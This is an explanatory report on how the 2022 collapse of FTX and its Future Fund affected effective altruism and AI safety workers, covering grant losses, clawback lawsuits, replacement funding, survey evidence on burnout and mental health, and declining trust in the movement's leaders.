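# Burnout and loss of trust among effective altruism and AI safety workers after the collapse of FTX

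## What did the collapse of FTX do to the people it was funding?

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used some of its money to set up a charitable foundation. In less than a year, the foundation's grant-making arm, the FTX Future Fund, had become a major funder of effective altruism and AI safety research. The bankruptcy ended the fund. Over the next year, people in both fields reported low morale, lost motivation and distrust of their leaders. Some worried about burnout, the lasting exhaustion, cynicism about one's work and sense of achieving little that prolonged stress at work can cause.

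Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others and act on them. Many of its members are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. This leads many of them to AI safety, which is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many other effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare, and not every AI safety researcher identifies with EA, but in 2022 EA funders paid for much of the AI safety work. The largest of them was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

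Most of the public conversation took place on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the EA Forum, along with EA conferences and a community health team. LessWrong, where AI is the biggest topic, belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. Lightcone later had a dispute with the FTX bankruptcy estate.

### How the money reached people

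The Future Fund opened in February 2022. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to the Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Future Fund, 2022). Most of that money, $109 million, was in 41 grants of $500,000 or more. Another 119 grants, a little under half of the total number, were under $50,000 each and together came to about $2 million.

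Those small grants came mostly from an experiment called regranting. The fund gave more than 100 outside people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each and let them recommend grants to anyone they thought promising. Staff checked each recommendation for downsides, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. Of the 119 smallest grants, 110 were regrants. More than 30 regrants paid for training or career changes. In one case, the fund approved money within 24 hours so that a law student could turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy.

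The program was designed to move this quickly, and the fund was pleased with its speed. But it also meant that many individuals had arranged their working lives around a single funder that was a few months old. The money did not spread far beyond the existing community. The fund's open call drew over 1,700 applications, of which it funded 69. Staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside, but most of the proposals they liked came from people already in EA or already working on the fund's causes.

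AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants but only about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Of those 76 grants, 60 came through regrantors. The largest AI grant was $5 million to Ought to build a research assistant on top of a language model. Cornell University got $1.5 million for alignment theory, AI Impacts up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI researchers, and the ML Safety Scholars summer program up to $490,000. More than 20 university students got between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mainly in AI safety.

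After the collapse, *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item that drew on the New York Times, put FTX's gifts and promises to more than 70 AI-related organizations at over $530 million. But $500 million of that was an investment in one company, Anthropic, which develops language models. FTX got shares in return, which the bankrupt company's managers could sell, so Anthropic's position had little in common with that of a researcher on a stipend. The remaining $30 million or so is a better measure of what AI safety lost. It is the Future Fund's AI safety money, and it fits the $20 million the fund had reported by June.

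### November 2022

Early in November the news site CoinDesk reported close ties between FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, much of which FTX no longer had, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of customers' money to cover Alameda's losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

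The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November (Reuters gives the 11th). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in a letter on the EA Forum that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected that many committed grants would go unpaid. They apologized for grantees' "difficult, painful, and stressful position" and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

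What that position was depended on whether the money had arrived.

Some people had been promised money but had not yet received it. The founder of Altruistic Agency, which gave free technical support to EA organizations, learned on 9 November that payouts had stopped. A regrantor had encouraged the founder to apply for money to hire a developer and an operations director. The founder had decided to base the organization in Brussels and needed a salary from it to qualify for residency in Belgium. All of the next year's funding disappeared in a week. The payment had been delayed because the founder had chosen a more demanding legal form for the new foundation, which required a royal decree, and the paperwork was still pending. The founder ended up half grateful for the delay, because losing a year seemed better than discovering that the organization had been built on the proceeds of a possible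 crime.

The best-documented individual case, in Howcroft's report, is that of a student who began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, relying on a $158,000 Future Fund grant. The money hadn't come by November, but he expected it before his first end-of-term bill, and when he read about FTX he didn't immediately realize it might affect him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

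Other grantees had received their money and had to worry about being asked to return it. Some of them also weren't sure they ought to keep it, whatever the law turned out to require. One American recipient of more than $150,000 told Howcroft they were already trying to return it. A commenter on the EA Forum called this second worry "moral clawback risk" and pointed out that it was hard to settle early, because what a grantee owed might depend on facts about the fraud that nobody yet had. A person could easily be in more than one of these positions, with half a grant spent and the other half never paid.

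The same American recipient believed, from the numbers in online groups, that hundreds of university students had received between $10,000 and $50,000. That estimate is probably too high unless it includes students whom other grantees paid. The fund's June figures show only 119 grants below $50,000 for all purposes, although it kept making grants until the autumn.

### How a clawback works

A clawback is a demand by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money the company paid out before it failed. The estate's managers have to gather what they can for the people it owes, in this case mostly FTX's customers, so they go back through old payments. Howcroft described a window of 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which would reach back to mid-August 2022. But Section 548 of the US bankruptcy code lets an estate recover "fraudulent transfers" from the two years before the filing. The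 Future Fund was nine months old, so that period covered every grant it had made.

"Fraudulent" here describes the company that paid, not the recipient. A grantee who acted in good faith could still owe the money, and having spent it on the work the grant was for isn't a reliable defense. If the estate wants a payment back, it typically starts by sending a letter. The recipient can pay, negotiate or ignore it. If they don't reach an agreement, the estate can sue within two years of the bankruptcy filing.

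In February 2023 FTX's new management publicly asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and said it might sue those who didn't. The request didn't mention the Future Fund. In April a bankruptcy lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen grantees had contacted him, with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million, and that none had received a formal demand. He expected many of them to "sit tight." That was sensible legal advice, but it meant not knowing until as late as November 2024 whether they would have to repay the money. Even a small chance of having to repay was serious for someone who had spent a $30,000 grant on rent.

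### What the estate did

The FTX bankruptcy estate tried to recover the large grants first. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of CEA and several other EA projects, agreed to repay about $26.8 million, according to BeInCrypto's *FTX Fallout Continues*. Oliver Habryka wrote in *Habryka's quick takes* that the American half of the organization was paying $22.5 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures announced the settlement in *EV updates* and said it would also spin off its projects. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, also returned all its FTX money.

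Not every recipient repaid in full. GiveWell, which recommends charities, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through an intermediary and had already passed it on to charities. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, minus costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and this repayment protected those charities from any claim.

By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and were working through it from largest to smallest. They had concluded that pursuing the smallest donations would cost more than it brought in, but they hadn't given a cutoff, and Open Philanthropy's legal team knew of many people with grants under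 $50,000 who had received letters.

The suit that mattered most to the AI safety community was against Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that acted as Lightcone's legal sponsor. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that the estate filed in Delaware on 13 May 2024, alleging fraudulent transfers. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* put the transfers at $4.9 million. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, disputed the impression this gave. He wrote that Lightcone had received around $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it before the collapse, mostly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and an office space that it has since closed. Another $1 million in the complaint was a deposit on a hotel purchase, which he said was still held by the title company and had never belonged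 to Lightcone.

Habryka offered to settle for about $700,000 of the roughly $900,000 that Lightcone had in assets and cash reserves, but the FTX estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer. In 2023, he left some of the estate's messages unanswered on the advice of every lawyer he consulted, and he came to think this was a mistake. He also tried to raise money specifically to give back to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund that.

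He thought bankruptcy law in general was "kind of broken" for nonprofits. US law already protects some donations by individuals from clawbacks, and he wanted it to protect gifts from companies and foundations too. Another commenter answered that this wouldn't help in a case like FTX, because the protection doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors. The commenter also argued that letting charities keep gifts made shortly before a bankruptcy would encourage owners of failing companies to give the companies' money away, and that charities had at least used the grants to do some work, while FTX's customers had got nothing. The point about incentives is hard to answer, but it doesn't help an organization that had no way of knowing anything was wrong.

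The case settled for $1.7 million. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka wrote that this was around half of what Lightcone had received, and that legal fees took another 15%. The cash came from Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of AI safety, and from the parent organization of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives. It was in effect an advance on future grants, because Tallinn planned to pay only half of any later grant the fund recommended for Lightcone until the withheld halves added up to $1.29 million. Habryka also wrote that the defense had taken most of his energy for a year.

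For nearly everyone else, the risk of being sued over a grant passed in November 2024, when the two-year limit ran out. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, an EA Forum post, explained that a demand letter wasn't enough to preserve a claim after the deadline. That required a lawsuit or a signed agreement to extend the deadline. A commenter in New Zealand noted that the limit there is six years, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire local counsel over a small grant. Another commenter, now fairly sure of being safe, gave charity an amount equal to their whole grant.

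A few cases continued after the deadline. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026), dated 27 February, concerns a suit against the nonprofit Goodly Labs. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) covers a dispute over $650,000 of bonus pay that a former employee wanted to go to the nonprofit 1Day Sooner. The estate lost that case in January 2026 and appealed.

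### Replacement money

Open Philanthropy, the obvious place for stranded grantees to turn, was cutting back at the same time. Within days of the collapse, it paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and EA community growth for what it hoped would be about a month. It kept its existing promises and continued to consider urgent requests. It also announced that it would raise the standard projects had to meet to get funded, because more of them would be competing for its money now that the Future Fund was gone, and that money had shrunk with the stock market over the year. It still expected to spend billions of dollars on these causes over the coming decades, which was reassuring for the field but did little to help grantees who needed money right away.

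Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether the bar for funding should rise. One argued for spending considerably more over the following year. Another thought that FTX's approval was no reason for anyone else to fund a project, and suggested three-month exit grants so that people could wind down and move on. A third accepted that the bar had to rise somewhat after such a large shortfall, but observed that the people, the ideas and the vetting were still there and only the money had gone, so an extra dollar should now do an unusual amount of good. This commenter proposed asking the old Future Fund team which grants they were most enthusiastic about.

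Open Philanthropy then invited applications from affected grantees, including those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It judged them by its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that a sizeable fraction might be rejected. It handled urgent cases first. Other applicants could expect to wait up to six weeks, or longer if their applications were borderline. A commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might be cheap and would spare many people much stress. It didn't plan to, and another commenter pointed out that an estate is more likely to sue a graduate student if it knows that a rich foundation will pay.

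Some of this money reached individuals. Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 to help Future Fund grantees change careers. It listed grants to organizations separately, including $350,000 over three years to the University of Maryland for research on how neural networks generalize. The career money was substantial compared with the roughly $2 million that the Future Fund had paid out in grants under $50,000 by June, which is a fairer comparison than the $132 million. However, its purpose was often to help people leave the work they had planned to do.

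Nonlinear, a small EA organization, offered bridge grants of under $10,000 to people who couldn't wait six weeks. The money came from its own budget and private donations, and the form took less than ten minutes. An intern there reported at one point that about 40 people had applied and about 10 of the most urgent requests had been approved. Around eight applicants needed an answer within a week, and one within three days. Ten such grants total less than $100,000, enough to cover a gap of a month or two for a handful of people.

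Grantees whose work didn't fit Open Philanthropy's longtermist program were the most likely to go without replacement funding. By June 2022 the Future Fund had made 95 grants, worth about $48 million, under headings other than AI, biological risk and effective altruism, such as economic growth, "empowering exceptional people" and better public reasoning. Some of those projects would have qualified under another label, and Open Philanthropy contacted a few global health and animal welfare grantees directly. The rest had to look elsewhere, as did anyone who needed more than $10,000 quickly or whose project had cleared the Future Fund's bar but not the new, higher one. Grantees who had already received and spent their money had no lost income for a funder to replace. They needed protection from clawbacks, which Open Philanthropy had decided not to offer.

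## How badly were people's mental health and motivation affected?

In December 2022, about one in eight people who answered a survey of the EA community agreed that the FTX crisis had substantially harmed their mental health. One in 25 expected substantial harm in the long term. The respondents were people involved in EA generally, many of whom had never had a Future Fund grant. No separate figures exist for grantees or AI safety workers.

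### The December 2022 survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that runs an annual survey of effective altruists, had already launched the 2022 edition when FTX collapsed. In December, it and CEA added a section about the crisis and offered a separate form to people who had already finished the main survey. According to Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, 3,567 people completed the main survey and 1,012 of them answered the new section. Another 300 used the separate form, for a total of 1,312. Some people had finished the main survey before the new section existed, so 1,012 out of 3,567 is not a response rate.

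Respondents rated how far they agreed with two statements about their mental health. Thirteen percent agreed that the crisis had substantially harmed it in the short term, and 4% agreed that they expected substantial harm in the long term. That is roughly 170 and 50 people, if nearly everyone answered both questions. Rethink Priorities called these percentages very small. That seems fair for the 4% but less so for the 13%, because "substantially" is a strong word, and someone who had slept badly for two weeks could reasonably have disagreed with the statement.

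The 4% figure was also an early forecast. The survey closed on 1 January 2023, less than two months after the bankruptcy. At that point the Cambridge student who lost his grant was still looking for other funding, and FTX's new management didn't publicly ask for money back until February.

Rethink Priorities pointed out that who chose to respond could have biased the results in either direction. People whom the crisis had hurt might have been more eager to answer, or they might have been avoiding anything to do with EA. If people who had suffered substantial harm were twice as likely to answer as others, the true share was about 7%. If they were half as likely, it was about 23%. The survey is therefore good evidence that most people in EA weren't in serious trouble that December, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how many were.

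More engaged people reported more harm. Most respondents were moderately or highly engaged, so 13% is probably too high for everyone with a loose connection to EA and may be too low for those who had built their careers around it. Men reported less short-term harm than other respondents, and non-white respondents reported slightly more than white respondents.

People who gave more priority to longtermist causes also reported more short-term harm, although they thought better of the community's response, so distrust alone doesn't explain the distress. One obvious explanation is that the Future Fund was a longtermist funder, and its collapse took away longtermists' jobs and plans. But highly engaged people are also more likely to be longtermists, and Rethink Priorities compared the groups one characteristic at a time, so the link between longtermism and harm may partly overlap with the link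 between engagement and harm. The results also don't give a separate figure for AI safety researchers, because the survey's longtermist causes also included biosecurity and nuclear security, and a person could rate AI risk highly without working on it.

### Severe cases

*From Passion to Depression and Pessimism*, an anonymous post on the EA Forum, describes how the writer fell into a severe major depressive episode after their main funder collapsed. The post doesn't name FTX, but several people who replied took it to be about FTX. The writer had left a good job after receiving funding for work in line with EA's principles, and had moved to another city. After the collapse, they felt deserted by the community and sought treatment. They had spent years putting off relationships outside the movement to focus on problems like an AI catastrophe, which now seemed distant and abstract to them.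 They asked readers not to contact them.

It's impossible to know from one account how much of the depression came from losing the money. But the author's income, their reason for living in that city and much of their social life all depended on the grant, so they had little left to fall back on when it failed.

Some of the people under the most strain had not lost a grant. Max Dalton, executive director of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), resigned in February 2023 after three months of bad mental health. In CEA's *Max Dalton transitioning to an advisory role* (2023), he wrote that in November his job had changed from building a team, which he loved, to dealing with journalists, lawyers and stakeholders at long and unpredictable hours. Despite therapy and a lot of advice, he had recently been close to a crisis, struggling to get out of bed and feeling "terror at the idea of sitting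 at my desk." He said the same change had affected many others, especially board members of Effective Ventures and staff who had stepped in to help.

All of this is consistent with the survey. If 40 of the 1,312 respondents had held Future Fund grants (the real number is unknown) and all of them had become seriously depressed, they would account for only three of the 13 percentage points. The overall figure is therefore compatible with almost any rate of harm among grantees, including a very high one. The question also didn't measure severity, so a person who had a wretched month and a person who needed treatment for depression could both have agreed.

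Many of those 170 people probably never received a grant. The Future Fund had reported only 262 grants by June 2022, some of them to organizations, and it's unlikely that most recipients both took the survey and reported harm. The survey had no question about the cause of the harm, but the others may have worked for an organization in trouble, lost savings on the exchange, or been upset that someone they admired turned out to be a fraud.

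### Burnout and other kinds of distress

In the first days after the collapse, CEA's community health team wrote in *Community support given FTX situation* that it was hearing from people who were "feeling worried, angry, or sad." These are ordinary reactions to bad news, not burnout. Forum posts from the following year often use "burnout," "depression" and "disillusionment" almost interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what people were suffering from.

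Most research on burnout uses the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that scores exhaustion, cynicism and sense of effectiveness separately. Researchers usually attribute exhaustion to job demands, and cynicism and feelings of ineffectiveness to a lack of support and resources. Even this questionnaire doesn't always distinguish burnout from depression or anxiety, and Rethink Priorities' two questions about mental health weren't designed to.

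Dalton's case is the closest to burnout, because the demands of his job had risen sharply and he was exhausted and afraid of his desk. Even so, he described burnout as something that might happen if he stayed. The anonymous author's work had instead disappeared. They described a diagnosable illness and a loss of belief in EA, which they no longer thought was grounded in reality.

Money worries are a separate problem. Someone whose approved grant had never arrived might be frantic about rent and still love the work. A new grant would solve most of that problem but do little for someone who had stopped believing in the work.

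Grief is the hardest of these to identify. A grantee could get replacement funding within weeks and still mourn the project they had planned, and people with no financial connection to FTX could mourn their idea of the community. Disillusionment may follow, but it is a change of mind, and people can become disillusioned without being unwell. Leaving presumably made some people feel better.

The December survey didn't ask about motivation. The closest measure comes from a smaller survey of 398 people in EA a year later. In that survey, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year, 31% reported no change and 29% had become more engaged. This is a modest net decline, but people who had left EA altogether were unlikely to answer. Those who became less engaged could have been exhausted, changed their minds or been unable to get funding.

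### Strains that predate FTX

People in EA had struggled with their mental health well before November 2022. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* covers 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. The organizers wanted to learn about the experiences of people who were struggling, not to estimate how many there were, so their results can't serve as a baseline for the later survey.

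A description of disillusionment that circulated on the EA Forum before the collapse divides it into infatuation, doubt and distancing. Newcomers discover people who share their priorities, and some change their careers and friends within a year or two. Later they notice that the arguments they accepted are weaker, or the leaders they deferred to less reliable, than they had thought. The more of their lives they have rearranged by then, the more it hurts to pull away. The collapse of FTX would have pushed many people into doubt at once, but the process doesn't require a scandal. The description also fits the anonymous grantee's account fairly well.

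In *My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023), published two months after the bankruptcy, Logan Strohl theorizes that people burn out by serving the values they think they should have while neglecting the ones they actually have. The piece mentions neither FTX nor money. Strohl's example is a person who cares about beauty, novelty and comfort as well as other people's wellbeing. After learning about threats to human survival, they become very frightened and decide that only impact matters. They stop designing computer games because it no longer seems justifiable. Over a couple of years they replace their career, friends and hobbies, and little in the new life satisfies the desires that used to motivate them. Eventually they can hardly act at all. They're exhausted, they panic when they think about work, and excellent opportunities don't excite them.

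Strohl, writing partly from experience, thought recovery from burnout could take years, perhaps a decade. Strohl's account describes burnout better than almost anything written about FTX, but it is one person's model, which Strohl called incomplete, and nobody has tested how many cases it explains.

On LessWrong, the distress was more often about AI itself. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, published a half-joking post advising readers to aim to die with dignity rather than count on humanity's survival. So many people responded with their own ways of coping that Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected them that month in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*. In one post in the collection, a writer called Valentine claimed that much of the site's discussion of AI was an addictive way of covering up emotional pain with intense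 thought. In another, Anna Salamon wrote about people who worked to exhaustion because they saw AI as an emergency.

When Scammell and DivineMango updated the collection in April 2023, five months after FTX failed, they wrote that it seemed more important than ever because of the large leap in AI capabilities over the past year. An AI safety researcher who felt hopeless that spring might therefore have been reacting to AI progress rather than to FTX.

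A later argument on the EA Forum is that EA's philosophy itself is to blame, because asking people to do as much good as possible sets a standard nobody can meet. People hoping to work in AI safety wonder whether they are talented enough, and even whether it would be more ethical to leave a position for someone smarter. This plausibly explains why some people suffer, but the survey data don't support the stronger claim that EA is bad for most of its members. In the main 2022 survey, 36.8% said their experience of EA had improved their mental health, 36.0% said it had made no difference and 16.4% said it had made it worse. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* concludes that the evidence "lightly points" toward a good or neutral effect for most people, but warns that those who left after bad experiences are underrepresented. Highly engaged people were more likely to report an improvement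 and also more likely to report a decline, so the overall result again hides some bad cases.

### More recent figures

The most recent data come from a 2026 survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org. It covered people working on AI safety, other human extinction risks, animal welfare and EA community building. Greenberg discussed the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in these fields. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

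Among respondents, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) and 59% reported some experience of burnout. About half (52%) said psychological difficulties at least moderately hurt their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or major depression. Therapists who treat people working on extinction risks told the podcast's host, Rodriguez (2026), about a similar problem, which they described as a chronic, low-grade state of emergency.

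These numbers are high but imprecise. With about 80 respondents, any of them could be off by around 11 percentage points by chance alone, and people with something to report may have been more willing to take part. Greenberg also noted that "burnout" can mean anything from losing motivation to feeling too stressed to function, so the 59% isn't a rate of burnout as clinical researchers define it. There are no separate results for AI safety. Without a comparable survey from before November 2022, the figures can't show whether FTX left people worse off. They do suggest that the work is hard on people even without a new funding collapse.

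AI safety work may not be much harder on people than other insecure work. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal *Nature*, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. AI safety has more money than most academic fields, but many of its entry-level positions last only a few months. A 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time staff at organizations that identify themselves with AI safety, and the people running training programs expected to offer at least 2,000 research fellowships in 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, and the first is probably an undercount, but temporary positions are clearly a large part of the field. MATS, one of the main training programs, followed up with 18 of its fellows five months after their extended funding ended and found that six were doing independent research and three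 were unemployed. Job insecurity alone could explain why people in that position have trouble switching off, though fear of extinction presumably makes it harder.

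## Who lost trust, in whom, and for what reasons?

In the December 2022 survey, 31% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, not counting people who had worked at FTX or Alameda. That is about 400 people, more than twice as many as reported substantial short-term harm to their mental health.

When Rethink Priorities surveyed people about the crisis, 58% said it had given them concerns about meta organizations, which build or guide the EA community. 55% had concerns about the community and its norms, and 48% about the leaders of meta organizations. Only 25% had concerns about EA principles or philosophy, while 66% said they had no concerns about these.

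Despite concerns about organizations, large majorities of respondents still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, in that order. More people thought the community had responded well to the crisis (47%) than thought it hadn't (21%). On a ten-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community after the collapse an average of 0.54 points lower than they remembered it being at the start of November.

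Thirty-eight percent said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly. Some had presumably lost faith in it, but others may just have wanted to avoid discussing Sam Bankman-Fried with their colleagues.

People who gave more priority to longtermist causes had fewer concerns on all four questions and trusted Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours more, even though they reported more short-term harm to their mental health. Highly engaged respondents had fewer doubts about EA's philosophy than others but more about its organizations and leaders, perhaps because they knew more about them. There are no separate figures for AI safety workers.

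### What people held against their leaders

The published results don't explain why people lost trust, but discussions on the EA Forum suggest several reasons, including what leaders did before the collapse. EA organizations had presented Bankman-Fried as a model effective altruist, and critics thought leaders had given too little weight to the chance that a crypto company would fail. Allegations also emerged in early 2023 that some leaders had received warnings about his behavior years before. Most critics didn't think anyone should have foreseen fraud on this scale.

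Other complaints were about the response to the collapse. Several leaders stopped commenting, citing legal reasons that one forum user found implausible. Six months after the bankruptcy, the same user couldn't think of any major change that anyone had proposed or made. The legal worries were probably real, given how much money the FTX estate later recovered from Effective Ventures, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a leader is silent on legal advice or has something to hide.

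Some people didn't want the old trust back. One commenter said it had bordered on hero worship, and another hoped that people would now form their own views instead of deferring. I think this is partly right, because some of the trust people lost in 2022 was misplaced.

### A year later

The smaller follow-up survey, also by Rethink Priorities, ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 among people who had answered after the collapse in 2022. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen a little further. Trust in 80,000 Hours may have fallen too, but the change was too small to be sure.

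Engagement had declined on balance, and 31% of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Another 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA, and about 6% had stopped for good. Only 4% had stopped working on EA projects altogether, though the survey largely missed people who had left. Dropping the name was common even among satisfied respondents, so it was often a tactical choice. The more drastic changes were mostly among people whose satisfaction was below the midpoint of the scale.

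In the survey, 41% agreed that EA had a vacuum of leadership, and 22% disagreed. One of the survey's authors later gave this result little weight, because the question was somewhat leading and dissatisfied people might agree with any criticism. A less leading question asked people for their own reasons for being dissatisfied. Of the 304 who answered, 13% gave FTX as a very important reason. More people mentioned leadership in general (20%) or the way EA chooses its causes (22%), and 16% objected to too much focus on AI, extinction risks or longtermism.

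Survey respondents remembered being 0.27 points less satisfied just after the collapse than they were when surveyed, which suggests that satisfaction had risen. But the scores recorded at the time suggest that it had fallen. Among people whose answers could be matched across the two surveys, the average score recorded in 2022 was 7.4, while the average they remembered was 6.9.

They may have misremembered. Rethink Priorities also found it plausible that they were thinking of a somewhat later time, when more details about FTX had come out and satisfaction was near its lowest. If so, satisfaction fell after the first survey and then partly recovered. Other scandals that emerged after the first survey could also have lowered it, including a sexual misconduct case and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's apology for an offensive old email.

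The 0.54-point drop in the first survey also depends on memory, because respondents had to recall how satisfied they were before the collapse. Scores recorded at the time show a smaller drop of 0.31, from an average of 7.26 in 2020 to 6.95 among people who answered *EA Survey 2022* after the collapse (Sleegers and Moss, 2023). The true effect could still be larger than 0.31 if satisfaction had risen during the boom of 2021 and 2022, or if the unhappiest people had already left.

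### Was the effect large or small?

In June 2023 Ben West, CEA's interim managing director, introduced a summary of the surveys by writing that FTX didn't seem to have changed attitudes toward EA much overall. He meant the attitudes of the general public and university students as well as the community, and he acknowledged the harm to mental health and trust. He was probably right about outsiders, since most had never heard of EA.

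Several readers thought he was understating the effect on insiders. People who are very unhappy with a community tend not to stay and answer its surveys, so most scores fall in the upper part of the scale and an average drop of half a point is sizeable. Individual changes also varied a lot. Of 951 people who gave both a before and an after score, 53% reported no change, 43% a decline and 4% an improvement. Most declines were of one point, but about 5% of the 951 reported a drop of three points or more.

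In October 2023 an anonymous analyst argued on the EA Forum that people's behavior had changed more than their survey answers suggested. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to effective charities, were down about 70% on the previous year. EA Funds, which lets people donate to EA causes through expert-managed funds, had more donors every month from 2017 than in the same month a year earlier. This growth stopped in December 2022, and by September 2023 the fund had about 20% fewer monthly donors than a year before. The Centre for Effective Altruism's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150.

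Some of these numbers overstated the decline. CEA found an error in its newsletter data and said that subscriptions had been flat since mid-2023, not steadily falling. The pledge figures stopped in September, before the end-of-year season when many people sign up. Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* reports 600 new pledges for all of 2023 and almost 900 for 2024. In a later evaluation, Giving What We Can estimated that annual pledge growth in those two years was about 40% lower than in 2020–2022. Together these figures imply around 1,250 pledges a year before the collapse, so new pledges still fell by roughly half in 2023.

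It's hard to say how much of the drop in pledges came from lost trust. The board of Effective Ventures, which was then Giving What We Can's legal home, had told the organization to pause its giving-season campaigns during the crisis. CEA and other organizations had cut back their outreach too. Less outreach leads to fewer pledges, whatever people think of EA's leaders. But Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can, also said that existing members had become less willing to recommend it to others, partly because of FTX and partly because of later scandals. That is closer to a loss of trust, and it matters a great deal to an organization that relies on word of mouth.

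Other commenters suggested inflation and the fall in crypto prices as causes. The analyst replied that both had started well before November 2022. Bitcoin had already lost about two-thirds of its value by that October, while donor numbers began falling right after the bankruptcy. Falling crypto prices also can't easily explain why activity on the EA Forum stopped growing. This is a good argument that FTX's collapse was the main trigger, but it doesn't show how much of the decline came from disillusionment and how much from the pause in outreach, because the collapse caused both.

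80,000 Hours' figures were steadier. Its website traffic, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for career advice dipped in the first half of 2023 and recovered in the third quarter. A member of its outreach team argued that the second half of 2022 had been unusually good and that EA was returning to a normal rate of growth. That explanation fits some of the EA Forum figures, but not donations to EA Funds, which in 2023 were close to their 2020 level. 80,000 Hours also had a larger outreach team than any other EA organization and kept advertising, so its figures may mainly show that newcomers would still sign up if reached.

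West expected the next community survey to show opinions returning toward their old level, and said CEA might change some priorities if they didn't. The survey instead found opinions slightly lower.

### The closing of the Lightcone offices

The clearest case of lost trust within AI safety is Lightcone's decision to close its shared offices in Berkeley. The offices opened in August 2021 for people working on extinction risks, EA and related projects. Around 100 people had more or less permanent access, and 500 to 600 used the space at some point. FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there, and participants in the MATS training program also worked there. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

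Lightcone told its members in January 2023 that its offices would close on 24 March. Oliver Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace later published their internal messages about the decision as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Habryka wrote that the offices had been worth running only if the EA and AI safety community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. His trust that this was true had greatly declined over the past year, "with a substantial boost by the FTX collapse." He could no longer justify the effort and money because he thought helping the community grow was too likely to do harm.

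FTX worried him because it didn't seem like much of an exception. He saw much of the community as similarly lax about honesty and similarly ready to justify aggressive plans by their expected results. He had the same concern about AI companies. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to build powerful models and be more careful than its competitors. That required trusting its leaders, and he didn't feel much better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders.

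But many of his doubts predated the collapse. In October 2022, he had written a long list of reasons for feeling that things were going badly. He thought much AI safety research was hard to tell apart from work that makes AI more capable, and that people worried about AI had helped speed up its development. He suspected many researchers were mainly trying to make the field look respectable. Influential people kept asking him to remove posts from LessWrong that seemed harmless to him. He also regretted giving in to pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices.

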